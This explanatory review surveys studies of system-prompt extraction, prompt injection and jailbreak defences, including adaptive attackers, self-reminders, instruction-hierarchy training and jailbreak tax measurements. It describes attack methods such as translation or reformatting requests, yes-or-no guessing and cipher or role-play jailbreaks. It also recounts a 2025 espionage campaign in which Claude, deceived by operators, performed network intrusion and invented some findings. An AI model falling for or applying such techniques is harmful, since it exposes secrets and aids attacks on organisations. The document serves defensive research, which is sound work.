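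Attackers recognised the decoys because the same wrong answer kept coming back, and told the model to ignore them. They got past the filters by having the model describe the secret in a form the filters did not look for. Some filters helped attackers, because a chatbot's reply could change when it contained the real secret, which let an attacker confirm a guess without using up one of the ten allowed.

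The rules favoured the attackers in one respect, since defenders could not repair a defence after the attacks began. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that real operators are not much better off, because an attacker can keep trying and operators can't update a filter constantly.

### Nine set-ups against a persistent attacker

Both contests used models from 2023. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) replaced the human players with an automated attacker that adapted to each defence. It sent ten attacks per round, scored the replies, and built on the most successful attacks in the next round. The chatbot had three secrets in its system prompt. The attacker and the chatbot both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters switched off to isolate the effect of the added defences.

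A reply scored 0.30 for each secret it contained, 0.10 for the chatbot's hidden name and 0.05 for each longer phrase copied from the instructions. The researchers considered a defence broken at a score of 0.9, the value of all three secrets, and stopped testing after 500 rounds if it had not broken. Without any defence, the chatbot revealed everything within the first 25 rounds.

| Defence | Rounds until broken | Attacks sent |
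|---|---|---|
| Screening of the user's text by fixed patterns and a second model | 39 | 390 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 | 490 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 | 840 |
| Statement that the system prompt outranks the user | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules at the start and the end of the prompt | 277 | 2,770 |
| Output filter in code | Not broken in 500 | 5,000 |
| All of these together | Not broken in 500 | 5,000 |

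The defence that repeated its rules at both ends looked excellent in a short test. After 250 attacks, it had leaked only one phrase. Scores usually stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round, so a short test gave almost no warning of the jump. The exact ranking of the written defences is less certain because each figure seems to come from a single campaign.

The output filter blocked any reply that contained text from the system prompt. In repeated runs, neither the filter alone nor the full combination leaked anything. (The paper gives the total as 15,000 attacks, but six runs of 5,000 make 30,000.) This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the scoring also looked for text from the system prompt. If the model had disclosed a secret in altered form, the filter would have let it through and the scorer would have recorded no leak. The attacker also used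 the scores to choose which attacks to develop, which did little to steer it toward altered forms. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring miss such leaks. Human attackers in the SaTML contest had routinely used altered forms.

The conclusion that every defence relying on the model eventually broke also needs qualifying, because no secret got out in a recognisable form when the researchers removed only the output filter from the full combination. In that test, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10, and one secret would have scored 0.30. Several imperfect layers together, including the screening of the user's text, protected the secrets far longer than any one did alone.

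Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and they recommend its product in the paper. Their comparison of models is still informative. With only their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reveal all three secrets in one reply. But each model attacked itself, so the difference could partly reflect how good the models are at attacking.

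### Better instructions

Security rules in a system prompt can be vague or precise, and better-written rules might resist attacks for longer. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) tested this in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, another study from April. They wrote 80 system prompts containing keys, internal details or confidential policies, and kept the 46 whose secrets the models did not reveal when asked directly. They then asked for the same content as a formatting task, using one fixed request per format.

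A reasoning model rewrote each system prompt to forbid partial disclosure, require refusal of any request that would transform the protected text, and put confidentiality above any other instruction. The table gives the share of prompts that leaked, averaged across three structured data formats and calculated from the published results.

| Model | Original instructions | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|
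| Llama 3 8B | 81% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 36% |
| Mistral Small | 70% | 16% |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 70% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54% | 6% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 54% | 20% |

Wording clearly matters, but the remaining leak rates are high for requests that were not adapted to the new text, and the averages understate how vulnerable some models are. On GPT-4.1 mini, the most effective format still worked on 63% of the rewritten prompts. Sahu and colleagues also noticed that one extra word in a request could change its success rate substantially, so an attacker who varied the wording would probably do better.

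Their figures aren't directly comparable with those from the contests. A language model judged the replies and counted fragments and paraphrases of the instructions as leaks, even when the key itself stayed hidden. The percentages for Mistral, Phi and Granite also correspond to about 30 prompts each, not 46.

Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, automated the search for better protective instructions. A language model proposed text to add at the end of a system prompt. Software tested each proposal against 50 extraction attempts and on ordinary questions, then returned the scores so that the model could improve on the best proposals. The search penalised any text that made the chatbot's answers to ordinary questions noticeably worse.

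They compared the result with an output filter that blocked every reply containing five consecutive words of the system prompt. The attacks came from a public collection that the search had not used. In a second test, each attack also asked for the reply in a particular language. For GPT-4.1 mini and 30 prompts typical of business applications, the average success rates were:

| Defence | Standard attacks | Attacks asking for another language |
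|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 59% |
| Output filter in code | 3% | 48% |
| Optimised instructions | 5% | 6% |

This experiment reversed the ranking from the Gemini experiment. The filter was slightly better than the instructions against copied text but nearly useless against translated text, while the instructions worked about equally well against both. A judge model counted a leak when the reply contained a paraphrase of the whole prompt, so the scoring could detect leaks that the filter missed. But the attacks were a fixed set, and nobody tried to develop new ones against the optimised instructions. The Gemini experiment suggests that written defences fail when attackers do so.

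*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor outside the model that looks for signs of an extraction attempt rather than for fixed strings. It checks each message without seeing the replies or the system prompt. It then compares the user's successive messages, because repeated rewordings of the same request can reveal an attack even if each looks innocent. Two automated attackers that adapted to its responses recovered almost no exact copies of a prompt, and partial copies at rates between 1% and 9%. The monitor wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of harmless traffic, and it relies on attackers not spreading their messages over several accounts.

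### One instruction, 363 models

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tested the same written defence on different models. Their project, Nevan, covered the text models that the service OpenRouter offered on 6 October 2026. Each model received a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it, whether in prose, verse, translation or games. An AI agent played the attacker, steered by a researcher.

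The "eight in ten" in the paper's title refers to the 296 of 363 models that leaked the code, or 86% if the 17 models that could not be tested are excluded. The agent tried each technique on the models that had not yet leaked, with no fixed number of attempts per model. Seven techniques prepared in advance worked on 234 models. Two more leaked after the agent had read the research literature, and another 59 while it worked unattended for about five and a half hours. The last phase took roughly 2,700 conversations and broke only one more model.

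Fifty models kept the code secret, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 leaked it, while the newer Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did not, nor did either Fable model. This suggests that some recent models give the system prompt much more weight when a user contradicts it. Age can't be the whole explanation, though, because Hermes 3 405B, an open model from 2024, also kept the code secret.

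Those fifty models each faced a little over 50 conversations, on average, in the last phase. The automated attacker in the Gemini experiment needed 2,470 attacks to break the defence that ranked the system prompt above the user, so the fifty might still break under that many attacks. The scoring also favoured them, because only an exact copy of the code counted against them. One of them, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, leaked part of the code, and an attacker might have worked out more by comparing its replies.

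### Why rules and filters miss altered secrets

The developer has to put the code in the model's input to tell the model what to guard, and anything the model writes after that can depend on the code. A rule against stating the code forbids only one kind of output, so an attacker can look for other kinds that reveal it.

In the Nevan study, 239 of the 296 models first leaked the code in response to a request to translate, paraphrase or reformat their instructions. The agent tried several of these requests early, so the number doesn't prove they are the most effective. But they often worked even though the instruction explicitly ruled out translation. A model may treat the request as routine editing and not apply the rule to it, which is how Sahu and colleagues explain their results.

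A longer list of forbidden formats can't close the gap completely. The SaTML secret had six characters, each a digit or an upper- or lower-case letter, which gives

62^6 ≈ 57 billion

possible codes. An attacker who halves the possibilities with each yes-or-no question, as with the bank's transaction limit, needs only 36 truthful answers, because 2^36 is about 69 billion. None of those answers contains any piece of the code. An output filter that searches for the code would pass them all.

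To keep the code secret, the model would have to refuse every question whose answer depends on it. That was impossible in Tensor Trust, because the model had to distinguish the right code from wrong ones. In a real application, ordinary software can make that comparison, so the code never needs to appear in the model's prompt.

A filter in code still has an advantage over a written rule because the attacker's text can't change how it works. It blocks the exact string every time, even if the model has been tricked into producing it. However, it recognises only the forms of the secret that its programmer anticipated. Optimised instructions covered more forms in the tests by Jawad and Brunel, but they work only if the model follows them. Since the two fail for different reasons, using both makes sense where a secret can't be removed from the prompt.

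### From guarding a string to refusing harm

Defenders in these contests had an easier task than a developer who wants a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, because they knew the exact string to protect and no honest user needed it. Harmful answers share no fixed string that a filter could search for. A request for a phishing e-mail may come from a criminal or from someone training bank staff, so a safeguard has to judge the meaning of the request and sometimes its purpose. Debenedetti and colleagues expect filtering to become harder when the target is a concept such as misinformation. An output filter's perfect record on three known secrets is therefore no evidence that a classifier can stop harmful answers equally well.

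A random code has no meaning that would make a model cautious. Often only a single paragraph in the system prompt protects it, whereas a request for help with a crime also runs into the model's safety training. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues say that a leaked code doesn't show that a model is vulnerable to harmful-content jailbreaks, and that a model might guard the same string more carefully if the prompt described it as a credit-card number. Their 86% figure should therefore not be read as a jailbreak rate.

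In 2023, Toyer and colleagues tested whether attacks that extract a secret could also get chatbots to give answers they would normally refuse. They adapted three attacks from the game to try to make ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard tell a joke about Kim Jong Un, which all three chatbots declined to do when asked plainly. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots, and the other two did no better than irrelevant text. Getting dangerous instructions took additional manual work. Some techniques carry over, but success at extracting a secret poorly predicts success at obtaining a harmful answer.

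A single failure is also more serious when the target is a secret, because an attacker who obtains the code has it for good. The fact that every SaTML defence broke at least once is therefore decisive. A chatbot that gives one forbidden answer has disclosed only that answer, and the attacker may have to start again with the next request, so for refusals the rate of failure matters more than a single break.

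The experience with adaptive attackers is more likely to carry over, because it concerns how people test a defence rather than what it protects. One written rule leaked a single phrase in the first 250 attacks, but had leaked the secrets before the 2,800th. Testing whether written reminders to refuse harmful requests also fail under repeated attack requires harmful requests and judges who can recognise a harmful answer.

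## Safety reminders in the prompt and the attackers who adapted to them

*Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) reports an early test of written reminders against jailbreak prompts. The researchers put short instructions before and after the user's text, both telling ChatGPT to be responsible and to produce nothing harmful or misleading. They named the defence after a psychological technique in which people use cues to help themselves behave as they intend.

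The researchers had noticed that many jailbreak prompts work by putting ChatGPT into a supposed special mode. They reasoned that a developer could likewise first put it into a more responsible mode by adding text before and after the user's. A reminder only before or only after the user's text worked less well than reminders in both places.

### What the reminders achieved

The researchers took jailbreak prompts from JailbreakChat and kept the 58 that succeeded more than 20% of the time on undefended GPT-3.5. They paired each prompt with ten harmful requests, ranging from fake news to malicious software, and ran all 580 combinations five times on each of four models.

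| Model | Success without reminders | Success with reminders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% |

The 67.2% is higher than an average prompt from the site would have reached, because of how the prompts were selected. The drop is still large, and the same reminder helped on all four models. It helped least on Vicuna, whose developers had put little emphasis on safety training. Xie and colleagues conclude that a reminder works only if the model has already learned the values the reminder mentions.

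Some jailbreak prompts were much harder to stop than others. The harder ones gave very detailed instructions for a specific goal, or forbade the warnings and statements of responsibility that a model tends to produce after a safety reminder.

The reminder's effect also depended on the form of the attack. In a separate test, the researchers tried to make GPT-3.5 reveal e-mail addresses from Enron's published correspondence. For the more common addresses, the reminder cut the success rate of a single jailbreak prompt from 62.6% to 21.0%, but it cut the success rate of an attack that took several steps only from 93.2% to 80.0%.

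To test their reminder, Xie and colleagues also wrote two attacks that told ChatGPT to ignore any instructions around the user's text. The reminder generally still worked. But they wrote both attacks in advance, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an attacker kept revising a prompt after each refusal.

A reminder to be careful might also make a chatbot refuse harmless requests. The researchers looked for side effects on twelve standard language tasks, such as translation and summarising, and found little change. Accuracy fell most, from 72.9% to 69.0%, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models rarely refuse such tasks, so these results are almost no evidence of how a reminder affects answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how phishing works, and the researchers reported no figure for refusals of that kind. They noticed that, with the reminder,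 the chatbot's answers put more emphasis on its responsibility as an AI, which users might find tiresome.

### One try, five tries and ten

The 19.3% for GPT-3.5 is the success rate *p* of a single try. If tries are independent, an attacker who makes *k* of them would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For five tries, that is 1 − 0.8066^5, or about 66%.

| Tries | GPT-3.5 without reminders | GPT-3.5 with reminders | GPT-4 with reminders |
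|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2% | 19.3% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 65.9% | 21.2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 88.3% | 37.9% |

On GPT-3.5, the reminder lowers an attacker's chance of success by 48 percentage points if they try once, but by only 12 points if they try ten times. An attacker would need about 5.2 tries on average instead of 1.5. The extra tries may discourage a bored user, but few people with a serious purpose.

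Real tries aren't independent, partly because some requests are harder than others. With reminders, the published success rate on GPT-3.5 ranged from 8.3% for the hardest of the ten requests to 29.0% for the easiest. Applying the formula to each request separately gives a 58% to 97% chance of at least one success in ten tries, with an average of 84% instead of 88%.

Differences between prompts can matter much more. Suppose that 11 of the 58 jailbreak prompts always got past the reminder and the other 47 never did. The average success rate would be 19%, about what the researchers measured. An attacker who picked one prompt at random and sent it ten times would still succeed only 19% of the time, while one who sent ten different prompts would succeed about 90% of the time.

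Attackers also learn from refusals, which often reveal what triggered them, so the next try can be better than the last. When that happens, the formula underestimates the danger. The formula is useful as a caution against relying on single-try figures, but it does not reliably predict what a particular attacker will achieve.

### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They used both people and programs to generate attacks and revise them based on how the defended system responded.

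The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for most of them. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed on every request in the test.

Three of the defences relied on text in the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, much as a self-reminder appears again after the user's text. RPO adds wording that a program optimised against known jailbreaks. Two attacks beat it 96% and 98% of the time.

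Self-reminders were not among the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. They cite self-reminders only as an example of weak testing, by which they mean testing with either a fixed collection of known attacks or a general attack program that nobody adapted to the defence. RPO is the most similar of the twelve, because it also adds text meant to stop jailbreaks. Most of the others target prompt injection, so the study's evidence against written jailbreak defences comes mainly from RPO.

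The researchers tested the defences against prompt injection with both a fixed attack from a public benchmark and an automated search that could query the system up to 800 times. The table compares the results for two models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
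| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard, a detector | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard, a detector | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence, including one that did nothing, would have scored perfectly against it on that model.

According to the paper's summary, the success rate of attacks against the prompt-based defences rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model that already resisted the fixed attack on its own. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack got through Spotlighting 28% of the time.

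Nasr and colleagues also conclude that these defences add no robustness. That holds for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the search typically needed 13 queries without a defence and 14 with either written defence. But on GPT-5 Mini, the attack success rate was 75% without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting. The size of this benefit is uncertain, because the researchers ran the search only once per scenario and say that results vary a lot between runs. They expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well.

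### What people found that the search did not

More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 of its challenges. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

The researchers could compare people with the automated search on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors people, because hundreds of them tried and the search had one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

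Most submissions failed. On GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching, only 0.2% to 0.3% succeeded, depending on how much reasoning the model did. If each submission had an independent 0.2% chance of success, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one of 500 succeeded. The low success rate therefore protected the model against most individual attackers, but not against a large number of them.

On several models, participants succeeded more often with a written defence than without one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. Participants chose how often to submit, and the figures pool beginners with experts, so the difference does not establish that Spotlighting made the model weaker. But the contest results also show no sign of a consistent benefit.

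### Why a written rule can be outweighed

These results fit a more general argument about why a rule in the prompt is a weak safeguard:

1. The developer's instructions and the user's text reach the model in one sequence of tokens.
2. Nothing outside the model gives the developer's part of that sequence priority.
3. The model's answer therefore depends on the whole sequence, including the part that an attacker wrote.
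4. So a written rule makes a forbidden answer less likely, but it can't exclude one.

The special tokens that mark who wrote each message don't contradict the first premise, because they are part of the same input.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued that language models were vulnerable to jailbreaks, leaks and prompt injections because they often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. They compared this to running every instruction in kernel mode, a processor state in which code can do anything and which operating systems deny to ordinary programs.

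If models weigh rules, as the third premise implies, the wording of a request should affect whether they follow them. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) found this in a test of 32 models. Grok 4.20 followed the system prompt in 96.3% of cases when the user openly challenged a rule, but in 86.3% when the user made an ordinary-looking request that would break it. Qwen 3 235B showed the opposite pattern, with 52.1% for open challenges and 57.9% for ordinary-looking requests. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models responded more to claims of authority or expertise than to the formal rank of a message.

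The argument shows that a written rule isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often such rules fail. Its premises would hold even if a rule failed only once in a billion tries. The failure rate has to be measured by testing, and training can change it.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

Because models lacked an order of priority among instructions, Wallace and colleagues proposed training them to follow one. In their instruction hierarchy, the system message outranks the user's messages, which outrank text from web pages and tools. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

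The researchers made two kinds of training examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if it had received the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed.

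Training improved robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. The researchers also tried explaining the ranking in a system message instead. Training worked far better, although adding the written explanation to the trained model sometimes helped a little more. Deep and colleagues later found that a written ranking of this kind failed under sustained attack on a planted secret.

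Jailbreaks were among the kinds of attack left out of training, and resistance to them rose by more than 30%. This is weaker support for the hierarchy than it seems. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers placed the jailbreak prompts in the system message, which has the highest rank. If so, the model can't have resisted them by ranking the user below the developer. It may have become more likely to refuse anything that looked like an attack. The trained model also refused permitted requests more often when they were worded like jailbreaks, which fits this explanation.

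Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. Two years later, another OpenAI team, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), made the training harder in *IH-Challenge*. They trained GPT-5-Mini on simple rules, such as never revealing a PIN, while an attacking model kept looking for new ways to make it break them, and a short program checked each answer.

Using programs rather than language models as judges made sense. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that language models often prefer an answer that obeys the user but breaks the system prompt. On one set of such conflicts, most of the judge models did significantly worse than random guessing. A developer who trained a chatbot on their verdicts could teach it to put the user's instructions above the system prompt.

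The average score on 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attacks as they went, and offered a bounty for success. Some attacked a version with a monitor, a second copy of the model that checked whether each answer broke the rules. The last column of the table applies the formula for independent attempts to the published success rate per attempt.

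| System | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | Expected if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 39% |
| After the new training | 52 | 11.7% | 19% |
| After the new training, with a monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 8% |

The formula overestimates in all three cases, most clearly after the new training, as expected if a few tasks were easy to break and most were very hard. The comparison is rough because the published rates per attempt have only one or two significant digits and the number of attempts varied. Still, the attackers succeeded on about a third as many tasks as before, even though they tried harder.

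These tasks involved rules such as banned words and secret numbers. For harmful requests, the model received a written safety policy in the system prompt and was tested on difficult conversations of the kind ChatGPT receives. The share of unsafe answers fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with no loss of helpfulness on those conversations. This is the best reply to the structural argument, since training made the same sort of written rule more effective. But nobody adapted those conversations to the new model, so the 0.7% applies only to fixed requests.

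The training reduced GPT-5-Mini's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66%. Its score for how well its style matched users' preferences also fell, from 0.46 to 0.40. The training had also included tasks on which a refusal counted as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left those out, robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the model refused more often, and its helpfulness score in the safety tests dropped from 77.3% to 61.3%.

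When the team trained an adaptive attacking model against the improved GPT-5-Mini, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed, though the monitor slowed the increase.

Other evidence on the hierarchy is mixed. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes that the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI's document on the model's safety, sets out a chain of command for instructions, but the paper also cites several evaluations from 2024 and 2025 in which commercial models failed to follow such a ranking reliably. Researchers are still looking for better training examples. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026) uses pairs of conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a program for each to produce a right and a wrong answer, so no human or model has to judge.

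The instruction hierarchy only partly changes the second premise. A trained model gives the developer's text priority, and the latest results suggest it can do so quite dependably. But the model learned this priority through training, and an attacker can search for inputs on which that training fails.

### Where a reminder is still worth having

A developer who rents a model over the internet usually can't retrain it, but can add a written reminder to the prompt in a minute. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, written defences had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary work. It completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defence, 75% and 73% with the two written ones, and only 39% with either of two detectors, Protect AI and PIGuard. However, Spotlighting, a written defence, lowered the figure for Llama 3.3 from 57% to 39%.

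Safety reminders are most useful against people who copy a known jailbreak prompt and give up when it fails. Xie and colleagues took their prompts from a public website, and the reminder stopped most of them on GPT-3.5. Many users probably belong to this group, since most of the accounts that Shen and colleagues found sharing jailbreak prompts had done so only once.

Reminders help less as models improve. Guo and colleagues found that repeating the developer's instructions after the user's text made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After the new training, such additions improved robustness little and reduced ability more, and some made the model less robust. A developer therefore needs to test a reminder on the model in use, with harmless requests as well as attacks, and repeat the test when the model changes.

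How much developers can rely on a reminder depends on how much harm one failure would do. The bookshop can tolerate a chatbot that reveals an ending to a customer who has tried twenty wordings, but a bank can't accept the same risk of an unauthorized transfer. Developers who need more than a reminder to prevent harmful answers use classifiers.

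## The 2025 espionage campaign and what a jailbreak gives an attacker

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for having Claude write and run software. Over the next ten days, its investigators uncovered an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations and banned the attackers' accounts as they found them. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic blames the campaign on a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into "a handful" of them, but Anthropic gives no exact number and names no victims.

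### What Claude did and what people did

The operators chose the targets and built software that passed tasks to several copies of Claude and connected those copies to other programs. To get Claude to cooperate, they lied to it about who they were and what the work was for. Anthropic calls this both role-play and a jailbreak. Unlike a DAN prompt, it gave Claude an innocent reason for the work, so Claude may not have recognised the harm.

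Claude then mapped networks, found and exploited weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. According to Anthropic's shorter summary, people made perhaps four to six decisions per target, such as whether to approve a break-in or which data to keep. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. The company doesn't define a unit of work, so the figure is a rough measure of labour saved. It doesn't show how much the attackers could do with Claude that they couldn't do before, since an ordinary network scanner also carries out nearly every step of a scan by itself.

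GTG-1002 probably gained mostly speed and scale. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and its own programming went into connecting them to Claude. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later. Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups may now be able to run such attacks. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic describes this group as well resourced and professionally coordinated.

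Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret. The operators therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Detection, and doubts about the report

Anthropic writes that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, but doesn't say which system detected it. The attackers had already broken into several organisations by then. A classifier that checked requests one at a time would have had little evidence of an attack, because each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic also found signs that the attackers had handed their access to other teams. The company notified the authorities and affected organisations, improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on earlier detection.

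*Anthropic's AI Attack Story*, a post on a software vendor's blog, correctly criticizes the report for including none of the technical traces that security firms usually publish, such as internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints. Other companies use these to search their own systems for the same intruder. File fingerprints might have been little use against a group using common tools, but addresses and domains would have given outsiders something to check. The two changes listed on Anthropic's summary page, the corrected speed and an added link, don't address this omission.

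The missing traces mean that readers have to trust Anthropic on who was responsible, how many break-ins succeeded and how much Claude did. They aren't evidence that the campaign didn't happen. Anthropic embarrasses itself by admitting that its product helped spies enter government agencies, but it also has an interest in the case, which it uses to argue that defenders need Claude.

### Measuring the jailbreak tax

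Claude's mistakes raise the question of whether the jailbreak had made it worse at the work. The campaign can't answer this, because models also invent things for honest users, and nobody ran the same tasks without the deception. Researchers call a loss of this kind the jailbreak tax. It is the drop in performance that a jailbreak causes, as a share of the model's normal performance:

jailbreak tax = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it).

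A model that normally answers 80% of questions correctly and manages 60% under a jailbreak has paid a tax of 25%.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, for Anthropic in May. They collected 28 jailbreaks from outside testers, government institutes and the research literature. Nineteen of these put the question into a cipher, and the rest used role-play and other techniques. They tested the jailbreaks on harmless biology and other science questions from five multiple-choice benchmarks. The models would have answered these questions anyway, so any loss of accuracy came from the jailbreak rather than a refusal. For each combination, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, both with and without the jailbreak, because a determined attacker would also look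 for the best wording.

The table shows the weakest model and the strongest configuration, which is Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort. Each jailbroken score is an average over the jailbreaks.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP (biology knowledge) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
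| VCT (virology, text questions) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

The tax averaged 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and only 7.7% for Opus 4.6. Most of the loss for Opus came from CloningScenarios, where the tax was about 25%. It averaged 3.5% on the other four benchmarks.

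The stronger models did better partly because they could read the ciphers. Opus 4.5 decoded several that Haiku 4.5 failed to decode, much as GPT-4 could read Base64 requests that GPT-3.5 could not. Jailbreaks without a cipher, such as role-play, lowered performance much less, generally by under 10% from Sonnet 4 upwards.

Jailbreaks also lowered scores more on benchmarks that required more reasoning. The researchers measured how much each benchmark depended on reasoning by comparing a model's best score with its score when it had to answer immediately. Reasoning added about 1 percentage point on WMDP and 25 points on GPQA Diamond. The jailbreak tax, averaged over the models, was 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. A jailbroken model may therefore recall facts almost as well as usual but make more mistakes when it has to combine them. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because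 there were only five benchmarks, which also differed in other ways.

### Why poor answers are less of a comfort

Developers could once take some comfort from the jailbreak tax, the loss of answer quality that a jailbreak causes. They could expect good classifiers to force attackers to use complicated jailbreaks, which would spoil the answers and leave little of use. There was evidence for this. Nikolić and colleagues, who formalised the jailbreak tax in 2025, found losses of more than 90% for some attacks in which a second language model rewords the request. The translated requests that left Vicuna producing mostly useless text were also consistent with this.

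For Opus 4.6, the argument mostly fails at its second step, because the jailbroken model still scored higher on all five benchmarks than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker choosing between the two would do better to jailbreak Opus 4.6 than to use Sonnet 4.5 normally.

Zhu and colleagues also tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that searches for text that gets a request past a classifier. They tried it with 25 harmful biology requests on the three models that Anthropic protects with such classifiers. Between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past the classifiers, and the tax stayed below 5%. Some of those exchanges may not have contained harmful answers, because an exchange in which the model itself refused would presumably also have passed the classifier.

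Most other attackers still face a trade-off. Most of the 28 jailbreaks hardly ever got past the classifiers. Complex ciphers got 52% to 92% of the exchanges through but reduced the model's performance by about a third. This loss of performance still helps against most attackers, and Zhu and colleagues recommend only that developers stop counting on it in safety cases, the written arguments that a model is safe enough to release. That seems right, since a safety case has to hold against the best attack, not just the average one.

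The 7.7% figure has limits. The researchers tested only Claude models and assumed that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Multiple-choice tests also hide part of the damage, because guessing among four answers is right a quarter of the time. Counting only the score above that level raises Haiku's tax on GPQA Diamond from 39% to 64%, but Opus's only from about 6% to 8%.

A more serious limit is that each benchmark question takes one answer, while espionage and laboratory planning take many steps. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers had a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training work as an agent with tools on 30 open-ended biology tasks. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, and all but one, including those without a cipher, reduced it by more than 10%. But the jailbreaks were not well adapted to this kind of work, and the agent often stopped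 using the cipher partway through, so a skilled attacker might lose less performance.

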